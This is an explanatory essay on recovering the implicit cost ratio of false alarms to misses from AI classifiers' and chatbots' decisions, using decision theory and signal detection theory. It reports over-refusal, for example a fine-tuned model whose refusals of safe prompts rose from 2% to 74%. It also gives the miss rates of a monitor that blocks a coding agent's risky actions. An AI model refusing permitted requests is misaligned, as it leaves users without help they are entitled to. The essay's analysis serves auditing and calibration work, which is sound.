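# Inferring an AI system's implicit cost of false alarms and misses from its behaviour

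## What does it mean to say that an AI system has a cost of false alarms and misses?

Many AI systems have to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether to act. A safety classifier blocks a message or lets it pass, a chatbot refuses a request or answers it, and a monitor raises an alert or stays silent. Such a system can act without good reason (a false alarm) or fail to act when it should have (a miss), and making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. How readily the system acts therefore implies how much worse one error is than the other, even if nobody chose a figure. Researchers can infer that figure from the system's decisions and compare it with what the system's owners intended.

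Suppose a filter screens 1,000 requests to a chatbot, 10 of them harmful. It blocks 8 of the harmful requests and 50 of the harmless ones.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests | 8 hits | 2 misses |
| 990 harmless requests | 50 false alarms | 940 correct rejections |

A miss is also called a false negative, and a false alarm is also called a false positive. The base rate is the share of all cases in which acting is right, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The hit rate is 8 in 10, and the false-alarm rate is 50 in 990, or about 5%. Even with a false-alarm rate this low, 50 of the 58 blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1.

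The filter makes 52 errors. Without it there would be only 10, all of them misses, so anyone who considers all errors equally bad should switch it off. Anyone who keeps it on must think a miss is worse than a false alarm. As the table shows, the filter prevents 8 misses but adds 50 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss costs more than 50/8, or 6.25, times as much as a false alarm. The cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm is called the cost ratio.

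The same four outcomes apply to a model that refuses requests, once acting is defined. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) scores refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. It treats any response other than a refusal as not acting, so answering a dangerous request with a clarifying question counts as a miss.

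### The break-even probability

The figure of 6.25 compares a whole filter with no filter. The line itself concerns one request at a time. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that a particular request is harmful, and suppose for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of an action is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability. Blocking goes wrong only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Letting the request through goes wrong only if it is harmful, which gives p × C_miss. Blocking is at least as cheap when

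(1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_miss,

and collecting the terms in p turns this into

p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, t. Dividing the numerator and denominator by C_FA gives t = 1/(1 + cost ratio), so t depends only on the cost ratio.

| Cost of a miss : cost of a false alarm | Break-even probability | Act when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 1/2 (0.5) | harm is at least as likely as not |
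| 10 : 1 | 1/11 (0.091) | at least 1 in 11 such cases is harmful |
| 1 : 10 | 10/11 (0.909) | at least 10 in 11 such cases are harmful |

If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the probability threshold for acting is 1/11, not 1/10 as readers sometimes expect. Suppose a system receives eleven requests that look alike, one of which is harmful. Blocking them all produces ten false alarms and allowing them all produces one miss, so the total costs are equal. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to a student at risk of dropping out. Unnecessary academic support costs 100 and failing to step in before a dropout costs 1,000, so support is worth offering when the probability of dropout is at least 100/1,100, which is again about 0.091.

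A system with a low break-even probability will act on some cases that are probably innocent. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, treats this as the central point and gives the example of a bank that rationally declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The base rate affects p but not t. In the 1,000-request example, a request with no evidence either way has a 1% chance of being harmful, so blocking it is worthwhile only if the cost ratio is at least 99.

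The formula can also be used to find the cost ratio from the threshold, since the ratio equals (1 − t)/t. Medical statisticians use it this way to infer how a patient weighs two harms, even if he has never put a number on either. For example, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains, a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below that considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy (0.8/0.2 = 4).

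### From four costs to one ratio

Correct decisions usually have costs too. Someone may have to review even a justified block, for example, so a full cost table has four entries, one for each outcome. The decision depends on only two differences between these entries. Blocking a harmless request instead of letting it through adds the cost of a false alarm minus the cost of a correct rejection. Letting a harmful request through instead of blocking it adds the cost of a miss minus the cost of a hit. These differences replace C_FA and C_miss in the derivation, which is otherwise unchanged.

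Suppose one operator assigns a cost of 6 to a false alarm, 1 to a correct rejection, 52 to a miss and 2 to a hit. A false alarm then costs 5 more than a correct rejection, and a miss costs 50 more than a hit. The ratio is 10, so the break-even probability is 1/11. A second operator who assigns 1, 0, 10 and 0 has the same break-even probability. Elkan states the general point that multiplying every entry by a positive number changes only the unit, and adding the same amount to every entry changes only the baseline, so neither affects any decision. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) is about inverse decision theory, the recovery of a decision-maker's costs from observed choices. It proves the matching result for whole decision rules, which is that any four-entry table ranks the rules in the same order as a table with a single free number,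 the break-even probability. Both works assume that a mistake costs more than the correct decision in the same situation. If that assumption fails for only one kind of case, the best policy is to act always or never, whatever the evidence.

Different cost tables can lead to the same decisions, as a loan example from Elkan shows. A German credit dataset comes with a table that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. Elkan objects that refusing an applicant leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so both refusals should have the same cost. The 1 is really a forgone profit, measured from a different baseline. The corrected table assigns 0 to every refusal and −1 to a loan that is repaid. This changes the bank's totals, but a wrong decision still costs 1 more than the right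 one for a customer who would repay, and 5 more for a customer who would default. Under both tables, the bank should therefore refuse a loan once the risk of default reaches 1/6. An observer who saw only the decisions could not tell which table the bank had used, or whether its units were marks or thousands of marks. For the same reason, a recovered cost ratio of 10 doesn't show whether the operator considers both errors trivial or both disastrous.

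A single cost ratio is not always enough to describe a system, for two reasons. First, a system with a third option needs a second ratio. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) let language models diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer, and so estimate the cost of deferring relative to a false alarm as well as the usual ratio. Second, costs can vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card fraud, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, loses the whole amount by approving a fraudulent one, and earns 2% by approving a legitimate one. A miss therefore costs about 5.5 times as much as a false alarm for a $100 payment, and 25.5 times as much for a $1,000 payment. A single ratio fitted to all of the bank's decisions would blend such values and describe few of its payments well.

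### Where the line comes from

In a classifier that gives each case a score, the line is a threshold on that score. Someone can in principle choose the threshold by reasoning about costs, but often nobody does. Elkan notes that standard learning methods, which aim at accuracy, produce classifiers with an implicit threshold of 0.5, so a developer who keeps the default has adopted a cost ratio of 1.

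*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose a weight for each type of error and set the threshold to minimise the weighted average of the error rates. The weights were 5 on the miss rate, 50 on the false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic and 2 on the false-alarm rate for innocent security questions that resemble attacks. These weights multiply rates, and each rate averages over a different number of cases, so the ratio of the first two weights (5/50, or 0.1) is not the cost of one miss relative to one false alarm. In the 1,000-request example, one extra miss raises the miss rate by 1/10 and one extra false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by 1/990. With weights of 5 and 50, the miss adds 0.5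 and the false alarm about 0.05. One miss would therefore count roughly ten times as much as one false alarm, even though the miss rate has the smaller weight.

A chatbot usually has no refusal score or adjustable threshold. Its tendency to refuse comes from the mix of example requests and suitable replies that developers use to fine-tune it. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. These refusals rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and unsafe answers on three broader tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look dangerous, also rose from 2% to 74%, though no one had decided that this was an acceptable trade-off.

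*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of overshoot. A training step that makes a model more likely to refuse a toxic prompt can also make it more likely to refuse any prompt it processes in a similar way. In the paper's experiments, the refusal rate for prompts that only seemed toxic exceeded 20%. The choice of examples can also partly correct the overshoot. When López-Ávila and colleagues added matched pairs of harmful and benign prompts, refusals of the benign prompts in held-out pairs fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. Moving the line alone would hardly produce such unequal drops, so the model had become better at telling the two apart. Signal detection theory measures this ability (d′) separately from the position of the line (the criterion, c).

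Developers often set a monitor's threshold for flagging with a written instruction. Claude Code, a coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the developers instruct the classifier's first stage to "err on the side of blocking". That stage blocks 8.5% of benign actions and misses 6.6% of a small set of real overreaching ones. A second stage, instructed to reason carefully, rechecks the actions that the first stage flags. Together, the two stages block 0.4% of benign actions and miss 17% of the overreaching ones. Anthropic says that a false alarm typically makes the agent retry once, whereas a miss can let it delete somebody's work, but doesn't say how many retries would be as bad as one such deletion.

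Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company alerts parents when its systems, and then human reviewers, find signs that a teenager may be in acute distress. It accepts that some alerts will be mistaken because it thinks silence is worse. That suggests the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm is above 1, but the statement fits 2 and 200 equally well. A needless alert takes some privacy from one teenager, while a missed one leaves another in danger without help. If the company doesn't write the ratio down, teenagers and their parents can't see or contest how it weighed these harms.

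### The "as if" reading

Nothing in the derivation requires a system to calculate p or to store a cost. Consider a crude filter that blocks every request containing the word "poison". Say that 1 in 11 of the requests with that word is harmful, and 1 in 200 of the rest. Blocking the first group makes sense at a cost ratio of 10 or more, and passing the second makes sense at a ratio below 199. The filter therefore behaves as if its cost ratio lay somewhere between 10 and 199, although it contains nothing except a word to match. (A narrower answer would need more cases near the line and trustworthy probabilities for them.)

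A cost ratio recovered from a model's behaviour is a description of that behaviour, and it can be a poor one. Yamin, Tang and colleagues look for the costs that best rationalise a language model's choices. They don't assume that the model weighs costs, but test whether it behaves as if it does. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, takes a similar approach. It finds the single break-even probability that best reproduces a model's referrals, given the probabilities the model reports when asked, and then counts how often the referrals agree with the resulting rule. If agreement is high, one ratio describes the behaviour well, but if it is low, there is no stable ratio and the fitted number means little.

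Economists and philosophers have long argued over whether preferences are more than summaries of behaviour. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the view that preferences are real phenomena behind behaviour, much as electrons are real phenomena behind what physicists observe. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) defends an essentially behavioural interpretation, but accepts that describing an agent's options requires some limited reference to the agent's mind. An auditor can study how a deployed system has been trading false alarms against misses without settling this dispute, because the errors affect people in the same way whichever view is right.

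Predicting a system's behaviour from its cost ratio is harder, because the ratio implied by its decisions can change even when its rule stays the same. If the "poison" filter is moved to a website for crime novelists, where only 1 in 500 requests with the word is harmful, it will still block them all. Those decisions would be justified only if a miss were at least 499 times as bad as a false alarm.

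## When can decisions alone reveal the cost ratio?

The "poison" filter's decisions were consistent with every cost ratio from 10 to 199. More cases near its decision threshold would have narrowed that range. Inverse decision theory shows how far such a range can shrink and how many decisions that takes, provided the observer knows the probability of harm in each case. Bayesian revealed preference, a method from economics, doesn't require those probabilities but usually leaves a wider range.

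### Locating the threshold

Laidlaw and Russell study a decision maker who uses the evidence in each case to decide whether to act. In their main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. An observer sees the patient's records and the doctor's decision, and knows how likely a heart attack is given those records.

A doctor who minimises expected cost treats a patient whenever this probability is at least t, the break-even probability (the paper writes it as c). Each decision therefore gives an upper or lower bound on t. If the doctor treats a patient with a 30% probability of a heart attack, t is at most 0.3. If she sends home a patient with a 10% probability, t is above 0.1. After many patients, the observer knows that t lies between the highest probability among the patients she sent home and the lowest among those she treated, but any value in that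 range fits her decisions equally well.

The gap closes as decisions accumulate. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate of t will be within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of observed decisions m satisfies

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε).

Here ε is the margin of error the observer will tolerate, and δ is the tolerated risk that the error exceeds it. p_c measures how many cases fall near the threshold t. At least a share p_c × ε of all cases must have probabilities within ε above t, and at least the same share within ε below it. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1.

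Suppose the observer wants to estimate t to within 0.05 and accepts a 5% risk of failure. Then ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69, and dividing by the tolerance of 0.05 gives 73.8, so 74 decisions are enough when p_c is 1. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, so that p_c is 0.1, the number rises to 738.

The formula works because the estimate can be off by more than ε only if the sample contains no case in the strip just above t or none in the strip just below it. One random case falls outside a given strip with probability at most 1 − p_c ε, so m cases all fall outside it with probability at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−m p_c ε). With m set by the formula, this is at most δ/2 for each strip, so the probability that either strip is empty is at most δ. The paper also proves that no method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor across all problems of this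 kind.

A fixed margin in t can mean a very uneven margin in the cost ratio, as the following figures for ε = 0.05 show.

| True cost ratio | t | Cost ratios within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 6.1 to 23.4 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 15.7 upwards, with no limit |

This matters for safety systems, whose owners often consider a miss far worse than a false alarm. To narrow a true ratio of 99 to between about 85 and 119, the observer must estimate t to within 0.0017. That takes about 2,200 decisions even when p_c is 1.

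Predicting a system's decisions is easier than recovering its costs. If few cases lie near the threshold t, an observer can be badly wrong about t and still predict almost every decision correctly. High predictive accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a recovered cost ratio is right.

All these figures apply to an observer who takes cases as they come. An auditor who can choose the cases needs far fewer. She can start with a case that has a 50% probability of harm, move to 25% if the system acts and 75% if it doesn't, and keep halving the range. After four cases the range is 1/16 wide, so its midpoint is within about 0.03 of t. (A language model that answers the same request differently on different tries would need several tests at each step.)

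Either way, someone has to know the probabilities. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows them, but concede that this is rarely true in practice. Using a classifier's own scores instead can mislead. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) examines a chest X-ray pneumonia detector trained with extra weight on pneumonia cases. The weights were 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, and the scores matched real frequencies only after a correction for the weighting.

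With a weight of 0.99 on pneumonia cases and 0.01 on the rest, a detector that minimises the usual logarithmic loss gives a score of 0.5 to an X-ray with a 1% chance of pneumonia, because 0.99 × 0.01 equals 0.01 × 0.99. If a hospital flags every X-ray that scores 0.5 or more, it is acting at a 1% risk, which implies a cost ratio of 99. An observer who reads the score as a probability will wrongly put the threshold t at 0.5 and the cost ratio at 1.

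Reading the weight from the training code would not fully settle the cost ratio either. *Misaligned by Design* (2025), which also studies chest X-ray classifiers with a 99-to-1 weighting, points out that developers may choose such a weight because they think a missed pneumonia is much worse than a false alarm, or to compensate for the rarity of pneumonia, which made up about 1% of the training data in an earlier study.

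### Why clear-cut cases are uninformative

If harm is either certain or impossible in every case, no case lies near the threshold and p_c is zero. Every value of t between 0 and 1 then leads to the same decisions, because the system acts when harm is certain and does not act when it is impossible. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer cannot recover t in this situation, however many decisions she sees. For any estimation method, there is a value of t that the method will miss by at least ε at least half the time.

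Their example is quarantine. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, whatever they thought about public health and personal freedom. But if a traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people who weigh health and freedom differently will make different decisions, so the decisions carry information about the weights.

The same problem affects many test sets for AI systems. For example, a chatbot test might contain 500 requests that are each 99% likely to be harmful and 500 that are each 1% likely to be. A chatbot that refuses all of the first group and none of the second gets a perfect score. This shows only that t lies between 0.01 and 0.99, so the cost ratio could be anything from 1/99 to 99. Adding another 10,000 such requests would not narrow the range. Two chatbots with perfect scores could therefore make opposite decisions about a doubtful request.

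Errors on obvious cases also don't help much in inferring the cost ratio. Laidlaw and Russell argue that a decision maker who errs under certainty must be either slipping at random or getting that kind of case wrong every time. If a doctor sends home a patient who is plainly having a heart attack, it is more sensible to conclude that something went wrong than that she thinks missed heart attacks do little harm. Likewise, if a chatbot refuses 2% of plainly harmless requests, that rate measures how unreliable it is but provides little evidence about its cost ratio.

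A useful test therefore needs doubtful cases, and a case can be doubtful even when its label is definite. Suppose a chatbot is asked about the largest safe dose of a painkiller, and most people who ask this are carers or patients while a few mean harm. The test's author may know which kind of person sent each copy of the question, but the chatbot receives the same words every time. If 1 in 20 askers means harm, a chatbot that answers has a t above 0.05 and a cost ratio below 19. Inferring the cost ratio from the answer requires an estimate of that share, which is harder to produce than a label for each prompt.

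### When the decision maker is imperfect

So far we have assumed that the decision maker uses all the evidence and minimises expected cost exactly. Trained systems may do neither. *Misaligned by Design* documents classifiers that were misaligned with their 99-to-1 weighting, even when measured by the weighted loss that their training was meant to minimise. Whether an observer can still recover the costs depends on what she knows about how the system departs from these assumptions.

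The easiest case is a decision maker who uses only part of the evidence, when the observer knows which part. For example, a hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. The observer then replaces the full probability of a heart attack with the probability given those two readings, and looks for the threshold as before. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the same formula for m applies, provided that a change in costs moves decisions in only one direction. Raising the cost ratio may add to the cases the doctor treats, but may not remove any. Any rule that acts when a score passes a fixed threshold meets this condition.

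An observer who gets the restriction wrong can badly misjudge the cost ratio. Suppose a filter reads only the first line of each message, and it passes a message that has a 5% chance of harm based on its first line but a 90% chance based on its full text. An observer who uses the full text concludes that t is above 0.9 and the cost ratio below 0.11, which would mean the filter gives little weight to misses. An observer who knows that the filter reads only the first line concludes only that t is above 0.05 and the ratio below 19.

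An auditor can apply this result to a classifier with a visible score by treating the score as the only evidence and measuring what share of cases right at the cutoff are harmful. If a filter blocks everything that scores above 0.7, and 8% of requests that score about 0.7 are harmful, then t is about 0.08 and the cost ratio is about 11.5. The score doesn't have to be a probability, or even a good measure of harm, as long as the share of harmful requests rises with it.

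Inferring the cost ratio is harder when the observer doesn't know which evidence the decision maker ignores or misweighs. She then has to infer the kind of rule and the costs together, and different combinations can produce almost the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell show this with two decision makers. With ε = 0.05 and p_c = 0.1, one has a t of 0.5 and the other a t of about 0.64, so their cost ratios are 1 and 0.56. They also weigh one piece of evidence differently, which nearly cancels out the difference in t. As a result, they disagree on only 1 case in 200, and an observer who never sees such a case can't tell them apart.

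The share of cases on which the pair disagree shrinks with the square of ε, so the number of decisions needed grows roughly as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Making the margin five times tighter multiplies the sample by about 25 rather than 5. The sample also grows with the variety of rules that the observer considers possible. If the decision maker relies on only a few of the available features, the sample stays manageable because it grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. The proof also requires a smoothness condition, which limits how quickly a change in costs can make the true kind of rule easier to distinguish from its rivals. Laidlaw and Russell give an example in which this condition fails and the costs can't be recovered.

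Even unlimited data cannot identify the costs if we assume only that the decision maker is nearly optimal, meaning that its expected cost is within some small amount of the minimum. Where few cases lie near the threshold, misplacing it raises the expected cost only slightly, so a nearly optimal decision maker could have put it almost anywhere.

Consider 1,000 cases, of which 10 have a 50% chance of being harmful and the rest are either certainly harmful or certainly harmless. A system gets all the certain cases right and flags the 10 doubtful ones. This is optimal if t is 0.26, which corresponds to a cost ratio of about 2.8. Now suppose t is 0.74, a ratio of about 0.35. If the costs of the two errors add up to 1, a false alarm costs 0.74 and a miss costs 0.26. Flagging a doubtful case then has an expected cost of 0.37, while passing it would have an expected cost of 0.13. The system loses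 0.24 on each of the 10 doubtful cases, or an average of 0.0024 per case across all 1,000. Anyone who assumes only that the system's average cost is within 0.0024 of optimal can't tell which error it treats as worse.

Another common assumption is that decision makers choose at random but favour the lower-cost option, and favour it more as the difference in cost grows. This assumption suits a language model that samples its answers. Laidlaw and Russell object that it can't describe a decision maker that makes the same mistake every time, such as the filter that never reads past the first line.

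Mistaken beliefs also make the cost ratio hard to infer from decisions. If a system treats a 1% risk as if it were 5%, and is only just willing to act on it, its cost ratio is 19, but an observer who knows the true risk will infer 99. Estimates based on a model's stated probabilities try to avoid this error by using those probabilities instead of the true ones.

### What error rates alone can show

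Often nobody knows the probability of harm in each case, or even what evidence the system used, since a neural network may respond to features that no one has identified. In 2015 the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean published a test of rational choice that doesn't need this information. Krishnamurthy (2025) restates it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. The analyst records only what was true in each case and what the decision maker did, then checks whether any set of costs would make this behaviour optimal, given whatever the decision maker had noticed.

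The central condition is called "no improving action switches". It requires that the decision maker could not have lowered its total cost by replacing one action with the other in every case where it chose the first. If it could have, its original choices can't have been optimal.

When a system has two actions, its decisions give a lower and an upper limit on the cost ratio. Suppose a filter flags 100 requests, of which 40 are harmful, and passes 10,000, of which 10 are harmful. Passing the flagged requests too would have avoided 60 false alarms and added 40 misses. Flagging them was worthwhile only if 40 misses are at least as bad as 60 false alarms, so the cost ratio is at least 60/40, or 1.5. Flagging the passed requests too would have prevented 10 misses and added 9,990 false alarms. Passing them was worthwhile only if the ratio is at most 9,990/10, or 999.

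The general rule follows in the same way. Let f be the share of flagged cases in which flagging was warranted, and g the share of passed cases in which it would have been. By the break-even rule, flagging the first group was worthwhile only if f is at least t, and passing the second only if g is at most t. Hence

g ≤ t ≤ f.

In the example g is 0.1% and f is 40%, so t lies between 0.001 and 0.4. The same reasoning gave the lower limit of 6.25 on the cost ratio of the filter that blocked 58 requests out of 1,000. The upper limit is 940/2, or 470, because 2 of the 942 requests it let through were harmful.

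These ranges are wide because f and g are averages, while t concerns the borderline case. The flagged group contains many requests that any sensible filter would flag, which pull f far above the threshold, and the thousands of innocent requests in the passed group pull g far below it. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

The upper limit is also unreliable, because finding it requires checking requests that the filter passed, and few of those are harmful. In the example, a sample of 1,000 passed requests would contain one harmful request on average, but more than a third of such samples would contain none and so would put no upper limit on the cost ratio.

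Two kinds of further information can narrow the range. One is a second deployment in which the system acts on the same costs. Suppose that on another site 60% of the requests it flags are harmful, and 2% of those it passes are. These rates alone put t between 0.02 and 0.6. The limits from the original site also apply, so t lies between 0.02 and 0.4.

The auditor can also divide the cases more finely. Suppose the auditor sorts requests by features that the filter also sees, and finds that 8% are harmful in the least suspicious group the filter flags and 3% in the most suspicious group it passes. The filter could have treated either group differently, so the argument about switching actions applies to each, and t lies between 0.03 and 0.08.

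| What the auditor knows | Range for t | Range for the cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shares among all flagged and all passed requests | 0.001 to 0.4 | 1.5 to 999 |
| The same, plus a second site with the same costs | 0.02 to 0.4 | 1.5 to 49 |
| The same, plus the borderline groups | 0.03 to 0.08 | 11.5 to 32 |

As the groups become smaller, the method approaches inverse decision theory, in which the observer knows the probability for every case. The groups must be based only on information available to the filter. If the auditor sorted requests by what the senders did a month later, the limits would be meaningless, because the filter could not have used that information.

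Sometimes no single cost ratio fits a filter's decisions. The "poison" filter's decisions required a ratio below 199 on its original site but at least 499 on the website for crime novelists, so no fixed ratio could make them optimal on both. Within a single site, however, the test for two actions is very easy to pass, because it fails only if the flagged requests are harmful less often than the ones let through. Any filter that does better than chance will therefore look rational for some cost ratio.

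### Adding the cost of attention

The full test also covers how carefully the decision maker examines its cases. Closer examination improves decisions but takes effort, so a rational decision maker should look hardest where errors matter most. The second condition, "no improving attention cycles", compares settings with different stakes. If a system examined trivial cases closely and serious ones carelessly, it could reduce its total losses by swapping the two levels of care, so no assumption about how much effort examination takes could justify its behaviour. This part of the test needs at least two settings, because in a single setting the analyst can always find an assumption that justifies the observed level of care.

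The test is stricter when the analyst already knows the decision maker's utilities. As Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) explain, Caplin and Dean took the utilities as known and asked whether some cost of attention could explain the decision maker's behaviour. Later versions treat both the utilities and the cost of attention as unknown. An analyst trying to recover a cost ratio doesn't know the utilities, so they have to use a later version, under which more behaviour counts as rational.

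Effort can also reveal the absolute size of the costs, which a ratio leaves out, because a decision maker will gather more evidence when errors are more costly. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) uses this in a simulation. The decision maker collects noisy observations one at a time, at a cost of 1 each, until it is confident enough to choose between two hypotheses. The analyst sees the final choices and the average number of observations. Because each observation has a known cost, the analyst can infer the costs of the errors in the same unit.

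The simulation had three settings, in which the two kinds of error cost 2 and 2.5, 4 and 3, and 6 and 6. After 100,000 runs in each setting, the true costs lay inside the set that the method recovered, but all the other costs in the set explained the choices equally well. To get a single answer, the researchers ran a larger simulation with 100 settings and ten million runs in each, and chose the costs that passed the test by the widest margin, with a penalty on large values. At the best of the penalties tried, the estimate differed from the true costs by about 4%, but finding that penalty required knowing the true costs, which an auditor of a real system wouldn't. The simulated decision maker was also exactly optimal by design.

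### Tests on image classifiers and language models

*Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021) applied the test to 200 neural networks of five designs. The networks sorted small pictures into ten categories, such as trucks, ships and cats. For each design, the paper compared 20 networks trained for different lengths of time, treating each as a separate decision maker. Every group passed, by a margin the paper describes as large.

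That is less impressive than it sounds, because the model is very flexible. For each group of 20 networks, it has 2,020 adjustable numbers and 2,180 inequalities to satisfy. The groups also passed a stricter version that gives all 20 networks the same utilities, but the average margin was about 20 times smaller.

When the researchers added noise to the training pictures, the fitted model predicted the networks' accuracy at new noise levels well, to within 5.9 percentage points. But the recovered priorities were much less convincing. From the utilities that passed the stricter test, the researchers picked the simplest, which gave a value to classifying each category correctly and no value to any error. These values work like the costs of misses, so dividing one by another gives, for example, the cost of misreading a truck relative to misreading a ship. The table shows the results for one design,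 VGG16, under three training schedules that differed only in how often the step size was halved.

| Step size halved every | Value of a correct truck | Value of a correct ship |
|---|---|---|
| 20 passes through the data | 170.69 | 1.43 |
| 30 passes | 11.90 | 145.99 |
| 40 passes | 17.09 | 20.28 |

The paper concludes from the top row that the network prioritises trucks about 100 times more than ships. In the next row, it prioritises ships about 12 times more than trucks, and in the last the two are nearly equal. This is probably because many different utilities fit the decisions, and small differences in the data change which of them is the simplest. A small change in the training schedule could conceivably have reversed what the network treats as important, but that is less likely. The limits on each ratio across all the utilities that fit would have shown whether the decisions favoured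 trucks.

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, applied the same approach to an agent built on the language model LLaMA, which rated texts on a six-level scale of hate speech. From 200 pairs of true and assigned levels, they conclude that the agent behaves like a rational decision maker with limited attention. The recovered utilities were higher for correct or nearly correct ratings than for others, and highest for correctly identifying the most toxic texts.

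This fits an agent that considers missing severe hate speech the worst error, but it is weak evidence. The researchers again chose the utilities that passed the test by the widest margin, and they acknowledge that these may not be close to the true ones. The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows exactly how often the agent gives each rating to each kind of text. If the 200 texts were evenly divided, each level had only about 33, so the estimated frequency of a rating that the agent gave half the time would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

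## How does signal detection theory separate ability from willingness to flag?

For the filter that blocked 8 of 10 harmful requests and 50 of 990 harmless ones, the error rates alone could only narrow the cost ratio to between 6.25 and 470. Signal detection theory turns the same rates into a single figure by assuming that the evidence follows a particular distribution. Engineers developed the theory in the 1950s for signals sent through noisy channels, and psychologists then used it to study how people detect faint sights and sounds.

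The theory also separates two causes of error that an accuracy score mixes together: how well a system tells cases apart and how readily it acts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small language models on a test of when to call an outside tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini tell the cases apart about equally well, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi calls it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't.

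### Two distributions and a line

Suppose a filter gives each request a single score for how suspicious it looks. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two sets of scores overlap. The filter blocks every request that scores above a fixed threshold. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests it blocks, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of harmless requests it blocks.

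In the standard version, both sets of scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example that fits our filter. Harmless scores have a mean of 0, harmful scores have a mean of 2, and the line is at 0.5, so H is 93.32% and FA is 30.85%. Raising the line to 1.5 would cut FA to 6.68%, but H would fall to 69.15%. The filter can raise H and lower FA at once only if the two curves overlap less.

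An observer who knows only H and FA can work backwards. Let z(P) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share P of the curve to its left, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. An FA of 30.85% puts the line 0.5 above the harmless mean, which is −z(FA). An H of 93.32% puts it 1.5 below the harmful mean, which is z(H). The distance between the two means is the sum of these, 2.0. This is the discriminability:

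d′ = z(H) − z(FA).

The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two means to the line. Here the midpoint is 1 and the line is at 0.5, so c is −0.5. In general,

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)],

and a lower value means that the system is readier to act.

The likelihood-ratio threshold, beta, is the height of the harmful curve at the line divided by the height of the harmless curve there. In the example this is 0.1295/0.3521, or 0.37. The equation of the normal curve gives a shortcut,

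ln(beta) = c × d′,

which here is −0.5 × 2 = −1, and e⁻¹ is again 0.37. The filter therefore blocks some requests whose scores are more typical of harmless requests than of harmful ones. If we move the line from one end of the scale to the other and plot H against FA, we get the ROC curve, and beta is the slope of that curve at the point where the filter operates.

Published values of c follow different conventions. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, measures c from the mean of the noise curve instead of the midpoint between the noise and signal curves. His example has 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials, which gives c = 0.385 by his definition and −0.20 by the one used here. The interpretation of c also depends on which behaviour counts as the response. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when to hold back, counts abstaining as the response,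 so the rise in c from 0.49 to 0.76 between two generations of DeepSeek models means the newer model is more willing to act.

### When a rate is 0 or 1

A system that catches every harmful request in a test has an H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which replaces each rate with (count + 0.5)/(number of cases + 1). Stanislaw and Todorov note that its advocates apply it to all data, even when no rate is extreme. A common alternative changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, but it gives more biased estimates of d′. Research on language models has used the log-linear correction, for example *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026).

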